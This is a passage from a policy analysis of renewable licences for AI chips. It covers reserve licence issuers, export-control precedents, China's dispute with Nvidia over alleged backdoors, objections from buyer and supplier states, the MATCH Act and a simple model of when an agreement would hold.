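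A chip version of the uranium bank could be a reserve issuer of licences. If an owner's usual issuer refused a licence for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a trade dispute, the owner could apply to an international official, who would decide using published criteria. Signing an extra licence costs almost nothing, so this reserve could cover every licensed chip, whereas the uranium bank can refuel only about one reactor. Delivery would also be easier, because the official could email a licence, while the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China to move uranium to and from Kazakhstan. But the official's key would work on every chip in the scheme, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

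Uranium also gives its recipient a more lasting assurance than a chip licence does, because a country that has received the fuel can run its reactor for a long time whatever the supplier does. The IAEA's statute allows the agency to withdraw material from a country that breaks its commitments, but in practice the country has to give it back. A chip licence expires by itself, which is safer for the issuer because it can approve a doubtful case and change its mind at the next renewal. However, each licence gives the owner only days or weeks of security against a cut-off. A reserve issuer would reassure buyers much more if it could grant licences for a year or longer, but licences that long would be useless against missing chips.

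### COCOM and Wassenaar

Supplier states have more experience coordinating export controls than sharing supplies. Belfield lists two export control groups among the models for a Secure Chips Agreement, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

COCOM operated from 1950 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members, most of them in NATO. It never had a treaty. Its members agreed on lists of goods, including semiconductors, that they would keep from the Soviet Union and its allies. Each government wrote its own export laws, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own offenders. Exceptions for the more sensitive items required unanimous agreement, so one government could block a sale by another country's company.

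COCOM came close to joint licensing, but it still depended on what each exporter told its own government. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japanese officials they were a simpler model. By the time the case became public in 1987, the Soviet Union had had the machines for years, and COCOM could not switch them off. If the machines had needed renewable licences to keep running, COCOM's members could have refused the next renewal. But they would probably have kept renewing until somebody exposed the lie, as in the case of the Malaysian shell company.

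The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, involves less shared control. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. But under its founding document, the *Initial Elements*, the decision on each sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", so no member can veto another's export. Members report certain refusals to each other, and for some sensitive goods a government must tell the others if it approves a sale that another member recently refused.

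License issuers could use a similar warning system without giving up any authority. If each country licensed the chips on its own territory, the issuers could share their refusals and their lists of missing chips. An owner refused in one country could still move its chips to another and apply there, but the second issuer would know about the refusal.

Wassenaar works by consensus, so one member can block changes to its control lists. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other members feared that Russia would do this. In 2024 the United States and several partners introduced similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement, which they could do because each had kept its own export laws. Members of a joint licensing body could not act separately in this way if the chips accepted only jointly signed licences.

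A deadlock would also do more damage in a licensing body than in the Wassenaar Arrangement. When Wassenaar's members cannot agree, its old lists stay in force, but chips would stop working if their licenses were not renewed. The members of a licensing body could hardly discuss each of the millions of renewals a year, so they would have to agree on the conditions in advance and let an official apply them, as the IAEA does with its uranium.

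## Objections from states that buy chips

A state that bought licensed chips would depend on their issuer for as long as it used them. No government has yet had to decide whether to accept this, because nobody sells AI chips that need a chip licence. Most of the objections on record are to export controls and location checks, and only China's came close to addressing licensing. Buying states mainly worry that a foreign issuer could cut off their chips, that the mechanism could be used to spy on them, that the rules could favour the issuer's allies, and that they might have no part in making the rules that bind them.

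### China's dispute with Nvidia

In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July Nvidia said it would resume sales, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents.

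The lawmakers' proposal was apparently the Chip Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). As described in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the government to study further mechanisms, including ways to slow chips down, which the government could later make compulsory. The bill did not call for an off-switch, and it would have prohibited features that disable a chip without due process.

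The regulator was right that American politicians wanted to track chips. Its claim about remote shutdown was weaker, because its statement named no experts and gave no technical evidence. Nine months later, Ansari still found no working prototype of an off-switch built into an AI chip's hardware.

Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's reply that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a company blog post in early August. The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argues that chips should never have kill switches. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

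The post objects to remote shutdown itself, but only part of its argument applies to chip licences. It objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, whereas buyers of licensed chips would know about the licences in advance. It also argues that any central control gives attackers a target, and cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. A licensing scheme would also give attackers a central target if one signing key controlled every chip, though requiring several signatures would reduce the risk.

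Even if Nvidia's denial is true, it may not reassure a foreign government, because the company signs its chips' firmware and could add a restriction later, perhaps on American orders. Its position on tracking has already changed. The blog post defended optional software that the customer controls, and in December 2025 Nvidia was preparing location verification as an optional update, according to TRT World. A year later it said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology. China's worry about tracking therefore looks better founded than it did in 2025.

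China may also have had commercial reasons to complain. In January 2026 it restricted imports of Nvidia's more powerful H200, and BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that different observers attributed this to security, support for Chinese chipmakers or trade bargaining. The concern would still be valid if China's motives were mixed, because an American license issuer could stop Chinese-owned chips.

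### Hospitals and armed forces

States that fear being cut off assume that essential services will come to depend on licensed chips, that the issuer might refuse to renew licences for reasons unrelated to how the chips are used, and that the owner could not replace the chips before the licences ran out.

According to NVIDIA's post, its processors are used in equipment such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. Licensing would probably not affect most of this equipment, because Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement mechanisms only in specialised AI chips. A hospital that sends its scans to an AI model in a data centre would be more exposed, because the data centre's chips would need licences.

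The second premise concerns the issuer's future intentions, which nobody can verify. The best evidence that allies worry about those intentions comes from the arms trade. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they fear American control through its software. Rising costs also played a part, and the case did not involve AI chips, but it shows that even friendly governments consider what a supplier could do after the sale.

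The third premise is plausible for any large owner. After the United States tightened its export rules in November 2026, an adviser to AI companies told CNA that he expected new projects to be delayed by months (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*). A single 18-day licence would expire long before an owner's replacement chips arrived.

### A reserve of prepaid licences

The simplest protection against an issuer refusing to renew is to let owners store licences in advance, which would give them time to negotiate, find other chips or move essential work elsewhere. However, the same reserve would let an owner keep working through an emergency halt. Petrie would require proof of use to prevent stockpiling, but this would also stop a hospital from building a reserve.

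A limit on the total work that each owner can store would help to separate the two cases. The treaty draft discussed earlier estimates that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach its limit for a training run. That is

16 × 730 = 11,680 chip-days,

where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. If no owner could store more than this, a hospital with 32 chips could hold licences for a full year, but a company with 10,000 chips could hold little more than a day's worth. Neither could complete a prohibited training run from its reserve alone.

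This limit has two problems. Many hospitals will rent computing from large data centres, which would have almost no reserve. A government could also requisition chips from many small owners, along with their stored licences. If 300 hospitals each had 32 chips and a year's reserve, the government could assemble 9,600 chips with stored work totalling 300 times the limit. It would have to bring the chips together, which location checks or inspectors might detect, but perhaps not before it had finished a large training run.

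Buyers can hold a reserve of licences only if their chips accept licences signed in advance. Petrie's basic version does, but in his alternative the issuer cannot sign a licence until the chip requests it. Buyers of the alternative would have to negotiate longer licences instead. At two licences a day, the rate assumed in one of his later calculations, they could lose the use of their chips within about half a day of a refusal.

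With the basic version, a neutral custodian could hold the reserve instead of the owner. The issuer would give the custodian copies of each chip's next 20 licences, which the custodian would release only if the issuer refused renewal for a reason the agreement did not allow. The copies would not increase the owner's normal allowance, because a chip accepts each licence number only once. Unlike the reserve issuer modelled on the uranium bank, the custodian would not need a signing key, so a thief could take only the stored licences, which permit a limited amount of work on the chips they name.

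The issuer could still stop supplying the custodian, but a reserve of 20 licences of 18 days each would give the buyer almost a year's warning. This arrangement suits a buyer that is more worried about an unfair refusal than about a war. In a war the custodian might come under pressure to withhold the licences, so an army would want to hold them itself.

### Other protections against a cut-off

A host state that held a signing key would be safe from a foreign cut-off only if its signature alone were enough to issue a licence. If each licence also needed a foreign signature, the host state would have a say in who gets licences, but its own supply could still be cut off.

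Aarne and Petrie's suggested rule, which requires only one major state's signature, would protect more buyers outside the group. If the United States refused to sign, for example, Malaysia could ask China. But China might want something in return, such as a trade concession, so smaller countries would still depend on a major state, though they could choose which one. A government that every major state opposed would have no protection, which the major states might consider an advantage.

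A baseline allowance would help hospitals more than armed forces. An army would have to submit its intelligence or targeting software for permanent approval, and it probably wouldn't want foreign governments to see that software. It could still use the allowance for small groups of chips, but that might not be enough for its most demanding work.

An agreement could also allow the issuer to refuse licenses only to whole regions. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock that lets chips work only near an approved server. If the chips do not identify themselves to the server, its operator cannot single out one company or newspaper.

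Licences shared across a region could be worse than individual licences for a state that fears a cut-off. To stop one data centre in Malaysia, the licensing system's operator might have to stop every licensed chip nearby, including those used by hospitals. But Washington would also have a strong reason not to carry out the threat, because American cloud companies run data centres in the same region and would lose the use of their chips too. A country with few American data centres would have less protection, so its government might prefer individual licences, which would let an issuer punish one company without stopping the rest.

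None of these protections would fully satisfy an army that might one day oppose the issuer. Such an army would need its own signing key that can authorise licences by itself, or chips that do not need licences. A baseline allowance and a modest reserve would remove much of the danger for civilian services.

### What a licence request reveals

The spying objection is that a mechanism that sends information to a foreign issuer could also send secrets. Critics have raised it mainly against location checks. CSIS reports that they worry chips that "call home" give attackers a new route for surveillance or sabotage. The Chinese regulator made a similar complaint when it summoned Nvidia, citing laws on data security and personal information.

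A chip licence can work with much less communication, because Petrie's basic design does not need the chip to be online. If the owner handles the messages and the chip sends no signed reports, the chip has no direct way to pass the owner's data to the issuer.

Licence requests still reveal information about how much a state uses its chips. Suppose a defence laboratory normally asks for 200 licences a week, each lasting its chip about a week, and then starts asking for 1,000. The issuer learns that the laboratory is using several hundred more chips, and may guess that it has started a large project. The laboratory could hide this by requesting 1,000 licences every week whether it needed them or not, but it would then build up a large stockpile of unused licences. To rule out stockpiling, the issuer would have to require proof that earlier licences had been used, and that proof would reveal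 how much the laboratory uses its chips.

Signed reports could also carry hidden data. Some signature methods include a random number, which a maliciously designed chip could replace with information. If each chip could hide 32 bytes in a weekly report, one report could reveal a typical encryption key. A group of 10,000 chips could leak 320,000 bytes a week, and at that rate stealing a 500-gigabyte AI model would take about 30,000 years. The main danger from this channel is therefore the theft of keys and other short secrets. Signature methods that use no random numbers would close it, provided buyers could check that the chips used them.

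Aarne and Petrie respond to the fear of surveillance by arguing that users would always know what they were disclosing and could refuse. This is a good answer if the system only verifies claims, but a much weaker one if renewing a license depends on the disclosure, because an owner who refuses loses the use of the chip.

The issuer could also ask for sensitive information, such as what the chips are for. A buyer that distrusts the issuer would do better to give these details to its own government, which would then vouch for it. Singapore already has some of this information. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that the government knows how advanced chips are deployed in the country's data centres, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also offered to help with American checks, and American officials had already inspected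 Megaspeed's site there in June 2025. The issuer would have to trust the host government's word, but occasional joint inspections could help support it.

### Different rules for different countries

Export controls have drawn complaints about unequal treatment, especially the AI Diffusion Rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule divided the world into three groups, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) explains. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips without an export licence. The United States would normally refuse licences for 23 countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Each remaining country, including India and the United Arab Emirates, could import about 50,000 H100-equivalent chips from 2025 to 2027 before further licence requirements applied. A government could double that amount by agreeing to align its export controls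 with American security standards.

The rule also divided the European Union. The eighteen allies included Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, so at most 13 of the EU's 27 members could have been among them. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also barred companies with headquarters outside the favoured group from using the rule's main exemption, even for a data centre in Germany.

The restrictions never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of them, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally removed the rule's worldwide licensing framework in November 2026.

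In the meantime the Commerce Department had considered another global scheme. Bloomberg reported on 5 March 2026 that a draft rule would base export licensing on the size of a purchase. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the leaked version:

| Size of purchase | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or equivalent | Probably exempt, subject to conditions |
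| More than 1,000 | Government approval needed before applying for an export licence |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government, and matching investment in American AI |

The government withdrew the draft on 13 March. A White House official had told Axios that the draft did not reflect the administration's policy, so it is weak evidence of what the United States intended. But it shows how rules that treat every country alike can favour rich ones. The United Arab Emirates could probably have met such conditions, but few other countries could match what it has offered the United States. According to Fudan University, the UAE has accepted American security requirements, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

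Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, worried that the worldwide licence requirement might be used for leverage in negotiations with allies instead of for security. The Fudan article, which is Chinese academic criticism and not an official statement, objects to American inspections and demands for customer information. It warns that data centres in Europe and South-East Asia could become American enclaves. Both criticisms concern export licences, but a chip licence could give the issuer more leverage because it could demand new concessions after delivery.

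The rule that took effect in November 2026 also treats companies unequally, by exempting American companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* says this creates a two-tier environment favouring cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The adviser quoted by CNA expects the rule to affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips more than firms that rent from an American cloud company. But the rule's other main part, on providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, has no exception for American-run data centres, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

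Some differences in treatment may reflect real differences in risk. Nvidia has attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, although only about 1% of the chips are used there. Wong said that most of them go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. That may be a normal business arrangement, but it makes diversion harder to detect. An issuer would therefore have a legitimate reason to ask Singapore's traders more questions than it asks a research hospital in Canada.

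Unequal treatment of buyer states would matter more under chip licences because a state's treatment could change after its companies had bought the chips. The 2025 rule put Singapore in its middle group, but the United States abandoned the rule's limits, and Singapore now faces a new licence requirement. So far these changes have affected only new shipments and transfers. If licence renewals had also depended on Singapore's status, its companies could have bought chips and later lost the use of them when the conditions changed.

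The issuer could reduce this danger by judging each owner's conduct instead of its nationality, and by fixing the renewal conditions when it sells the chip. It would then need to define in advance the emergencies in which it could change them. Powerful states would still have the most influence over the original conditions, but a buyer could at least weigh those conditions against the price before committing.

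### Rules made without the buyers

The fourth objection concerns how the rules were made, so it would remain even if the rules themselves were fair. Völkerrechtsblog argues that most countries had no meaningful part in designing the 2025 tiers. The United States accepted public comments, but foreign governments could not effectively challenge the basic premises. The article calls for published criteria, participation by the affected states and a way to appeal.

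States that buy chips have responded very differently to American rules. China's foreign ministry condemned the November 2026 rule as economic coercion and promised to defend China's interests, according to *China Threatens Retaliation* (IBTimes UK). Singapore sought an accommodation. *US chip export control* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that its ministries were still studying the details the next morning but had been in contact with American officials. A government spokesperson said that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply, though he was unsure how the rule would affect companies' financing.

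Neither South-East Asian government publicly denied that the United States could set these conditions. They may largely accept its reasons, or they may have concluded that they would get fewer chips if they protested. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained, though, that American law-enforcement agencies did little to help its own investigations into Megaspeed and other firms, despite repeated requests.

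In reply to this objection, Aarne and Petrie argue that if rule changes need the buying states' signatures, those states keep their say even when a new American government would prefer to ignore them. Export controls don't guarantee this, because the American government can change them without foreign consent. Aarne and Petrie also expect governments that consider AI very dangerous to impose controls anyway. On that view, buyers should compare shared licensing with stricter American controls rather than with free access.

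This reply works only if buyers receive keys and the chip maker cannot override those keys through the firmware. A licensing scheme with a single American issuer would give buyers no more say than they have now and make them more dependent. A seat on an advisory committee would let them hear about changes earlier, but the issuer could still refuse their licences.

### Export rights and chips already sold

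States have a generally recognised right to control what leaves their territory, and Völkerrechtsblog describes the limits on this right as modest. The main trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, governs some export restrictions but has a broad exception for national security. In a dispute over Russian transit restrictions, a World Trade Organization panel held, contrary to the American position, that a state's use of this exception is open to some review, but it left governments a lot of discretion. No panel has applied the treaty to export controls on AI chips.

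Völkerrechtsblog also argues that the tier system undermines the equality of states and their right to development. These are reasons to reform the system, but the article identifies no legal rule that obliges one country to sell advanced chips to another. A buyer that simply wants more chips therefore has a weak legal case.

A state that buys chips has a better case if the chips are already on its territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless international law permits it. American inspectors could not force their way into a Malaysian data centre, for example. But an American official who declines to sign a licence for a chip in Malaysia does not act in Malaysia, even though the chip eventually stops working.

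The answer may depend on how lawyers classify the licence. If each licence counts as a new export, the United States can argue that it is only refusing to send something from its own territory. The American rule on software keys, discussed earlier, supports this view because it applies export controls to some renewals. Malaysia could reply that the licence has no use except to control a machine it has already admitted, and that withholding it disables property on Malaysian soil. Malaysia's argument would be stronger if the issuer had promised renewals and then stopped them over an unrelated dispute, and stronger still if the chip maker sent a hidden firmware update that disabled the chip, since that would be an act and not just a refusal.

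American export law already covers more than shipments abroad. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip that stays in the same building can undergo a "transfer (in-country)" when its owner starts using it for a restricted purpose. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and WilmerHale questions whether the existing statute authorizes every part of the new rule. Congress could settle that question of American law, but not the question of what the United States may do to chips in other countries.

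The host state's consent would remove most of the legal doubt. A purchase contract can bind the owner to the licence conditions, but the exporting state would need a treaty or another agreement to get the host state's consent. The host could ask for a signing key or a guaranteed reserve in return.

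## Objections from states that control chip supply

A host state that wants a signing key is asking the supplier states to share control over chips that depend on their companies. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each control a step in chip production that other countries cannot easily replace. They can already refuse to sell new chips, or the machines and parts needed to make them, and some of them could lose influence if control moved to whoever signs licences.

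### Who holds which step

An AI chip starts as a design, which a factory prints onto silicon. The printing requires lithography machines, which project the circuit's pattern with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data.

American companies, led by Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC had 72.5% of the world market for chips made to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* gives its competitors' shares. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's lead in the most advanced ones is probably larger. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines,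 according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The table's estimated revenue shares for high-bandwidth memory come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). They add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding.

| Step | Main holders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies | Most advanced AI chips |
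| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% |
| | Samsung (South Korea) | 5.9% |
| | SMIC (China) | 5.4% |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea) | 50% |
| | Samsung (South Korea) | 33% |
| | Micron (United States) | 18% |

Japan mainly supplies other chipmaking equipment, especially from Tokyo Electron, which competes with American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. China has companies at several steps of the supply chain. Its memory maker CXMT has 9% of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but the three leading DRAM makers hold almost all of the market for high-bandwidth memory.

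No state controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories, which depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers also need key American parts, as Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs* reported in 2023. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could keep the chain divided on purpose, so that no country or bloc could leave an agreement and make unrestricted chips by itself.

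Producing new chips therefore already requires something like every supplier's approval. But a supplier's refusal takes effect slowly, because existing factories and chips keep running. The American government can also partly override other suppliers' decisions, since its export law applies to many foreign products made with American parts or technology.

### What the United States would give up

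The main American objection is that shared licensing would replace a power the United States can use alone with one that other states can veto. In November 2026, the United States imposed new requirements on chips going to Malaysia and Singapore without either government's consent. In a joint body, it might have to persuade several governments before acting, while the chips it was worried about kept running.

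This objection partly overstates the loss, because the United States cannot currently stop a chip from working after delivery and so would not be giving up a power it already has. It could also keep sole control of its export licences and share control of only the chip licences.

Under shared control, the United States would lose the chance to build a licensing system that it alone controlled. If American data centres used the same licensed chips, foreign governments could also stop American computers. The United States could exempt its own chips, but other states would then have little reason to regard the control as shared.

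A rival with a veto could also delay the leader. If China refused to license a large American training run for three months while its own laboratories kept working, the United States would lose three months of its lead. The gap would change less if the refusal stopped similar runs in both countries, so an American negotiator would want any refusal to bind the state that made it. Even then, a pause would help the country that was behind if it used the time to build factories or learn the leader's methods.

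### What the other suppliers would give up

The smaller supplier states have bargaining power because other countries need their products, and chip licensing would make part of that power less useful. A Dutch refusal to sell a lithography machine affects chips not yet made, whereas a license issuer can stop finished chips within days or weeks. Without a signing key, the Netherlands would have less influence than the issuer over the chips its machines helped to make. A key would give it a power over finished chips that it lacks today, so whether it should object depends mostly on how the members divide the votes.

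Taiwan has the most to lose from a bad division of licensing authority. Its chip factories are one reason other countries care about its security, and China claims the island as its territory. Under the treaty draft discussed earlier, Taiwan would still make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would have a veto over their use.

South Korea's two memory companies together earn about 83% of the revenue from high-bandwidth memory, which would give Seoul a strong claim to a vote. But South Korea's commercial interests differ from those of the Netherlands. Tighter limits on chipmaking tools would reduce ASML's sales, while VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng"* suggests that the same limits could help Samsung and SK hynix by holding back Chinese memory makers. The supplier states might therefore vote together less often than one would expect of allies.

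If buyers avoided licensed chips, TSMC and the memory makers could lose sales along with Nvidia, even if they and their governments had no part in deciding which licences to refuse.

### The Match Act

The dispute over the Match Act, an American bill on chipmaking equipment, shows that friendly governments can struggle to share control of chip supply even when they largely agree on why it should be controlled.

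The dispute predates the bill. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced controls on advanced chipmaking tools after reaching an agreement with the United States. That October the United States restricted two more ASML models because they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to obtain licences from both governments, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. In 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of the two models, but it copied the relevant American wording into its own rules, so the United States had largely written the terms.

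The Match Act would make this pressure systematic. As introduced in April 2026, it would have given allies 150 days to match American controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a later committee version, allows more time and sets out these steps:

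1. American agencies have 90 days to identify the tools that China cannot replace and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They also begin negotiating with allies that make such tools.
2. After 240 days, they either certify that every such ally has adopted equivalent controls or tell Congress which ones have not. The Commerce Department can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
3. If any ally has not complied, the United States extends its own controls to that ally's companies. It can do so through any American content in their products, however small.
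4. If the ally later adopts matching controls, the United States can lift its own. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules or the way it applies them.

An ally could thus keep issuing its own export licences, but only while it made much the same decisions as the United States. A host state that held the signing key for chip licences could be in a similar position if its supplier threatened to stop selling it chips whenever it approved a customer the supplier objected to.

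The dispute over servicing is even more like chip licensing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Servicing therefore gives a supplier power over a machine long after the sale, much as a renewable licence would, though it works more slowly and less precisely.

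Early versions of the bill would have blocked such servicing. According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill and had softened the ban to a requirement for American permission. That may save ASML some revenue, but it doesn't answer the Dutch complaint about authority, because American officials would still decide whether Dutch engineers could repair ASML's machines.

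The Dutch foreign ministry has called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and wants to decide export controls nationally, case by case. The Netherlands also has a commercial reason to object, since China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company's finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut its operating income by 16–17%. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He also said that Brussels and Washington both wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced technology. They disagree mainly about who should set the controls and who should bear the financial losses.

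Supporters of the MATCH Act reasonably argue that if each country supplying chipmaking tools sets its own limits, China can buy from the least strict one, and the strict ones lose sales without improving anyone's security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that without these tools China probably couldn't make its own advanced chips for years. A joint licensing body that needed only one member's signature would likewise let buyers go to the least strict member.

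The bill could also leave American negotiators with less to offer. Digi24 reports that the White House told European officials the initiative came from Congress, not the administration, and that Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's main sponsor, refused to amend it to protect European industry. If Congress fixes the terms of control in law, a president can't trade them away in talks on shared licensing. The committee version would expire after five years, though.

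### Do controls create substitutes?

Supporters of shared control reply that a state weakens its power over supply by using it alone, because buyers respond by building substitutes. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese factories also stocked up on foreign machines while they could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and by one estimate China now has at least 340 of the company's deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. The long negotiating period in the Match Act would give the factories more time to stockpile, and the House committee text treats stockpiling during an extension as a risk.

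But China can buy more domestic tools without replacing the foreign supply chain. Industry insiders estimate that when Chinese factories make advanced chips with older machines, only about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable, compared with a normal 80%. China's three largest contract chipmakers had 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. Their share fell because demand for advanced chips grew faster than their sales. SMIC's revenue still rose by 20% in that quarter alone.

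The export controls seem to have encouraged Chinese toolmakers without yet producing an equal supply of advanced chips. It is hard to know how much China would have invested in these toolmakers anyway. A licence that only the United States could sign would give buyers a further reason to look for substitutes, since they could lose the use of chips they already had. Giving buyers' governments a share in the licensing would weaken that reason but probably not remove it, because a government with one vote out of five could still be outvoted. Domestic chip factories would protect it if that happened.

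### Two kinds of guarantee

The other reply concerns states that fear falling behind. If advanced AI helps its developer build still better AI, an early lead could grow until no rival could catch up. A country with strong armed forces but weaker AI might then feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it. Aarne and Petrie argue that a binding share in control could reduce this pressure, because the leader could not take that share back after pulling further ahead. An ordinary promise to share the benefits later would be much less reassuring.

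They distinguish two kinds of assurance. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any major state from getting too far ahead in AI, and could take several forms:

- States could cap the size of models or the computation used to train them. This is relatively easy to check, but better methods would still produce more capable models within the cap.
- They could cap each country's total data-centre computing. This would need good tracking of chip production but no special hardware on the chips.
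- The leader could share access to its best models, perhaps at a market price. States could run these models privately on secure chips, without being able to copy them or remove their safeguards.
- Each bloc could hold a veto over much of the others' computing through chip licences.

Aarne and Petrie describe the mutual veto as a less explosive version of the deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They also consider moving all frontier development into a single international project, which they think is a lot to ask politically.

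A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep advancing if it showed that its AI would not threaten other countries' independence. The leader could promise not to develop technology that undermined their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The first promise would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to recognise dangerous technologies that nobody had yet foreseen. The second might require hardware that could prove a drone's software would prevent it from attacking, an idea Aarne and Petrie count among their most speculative.

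Leading states would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since it would let them keep most of the gains from AI. Lagging states have reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early. If they accepted the weaker sovereignty guarantee and an unforeseen weapon appeared ten years later, they would have to renegotiate from a much worse economic and technological position.

This suggests that the United States would favour sovereignty guarantees and China would favour a balance of power. The choice is less clear for the smaller supplier states. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear protection, so a promise to preserve nuclear deterrents might protect them from China, but it would not protect them from American pressure over their exports. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States and would need the wider promise about offensive weapons. None of the four would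 necessarily gain from a balance of power negotiated between Washington and Beijing.

### When would an agreement hold?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether two rival states would keep an agreement to limit AI development. Each state values the agreement at 1. If either breaks it, both start racing, and the race ends in a catastrophe with probability P. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Winning is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing.

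The first defector can therefore expect U × (1 − P) × q, and keeping the agreement is better when

U × (1 − P) × q < 1.

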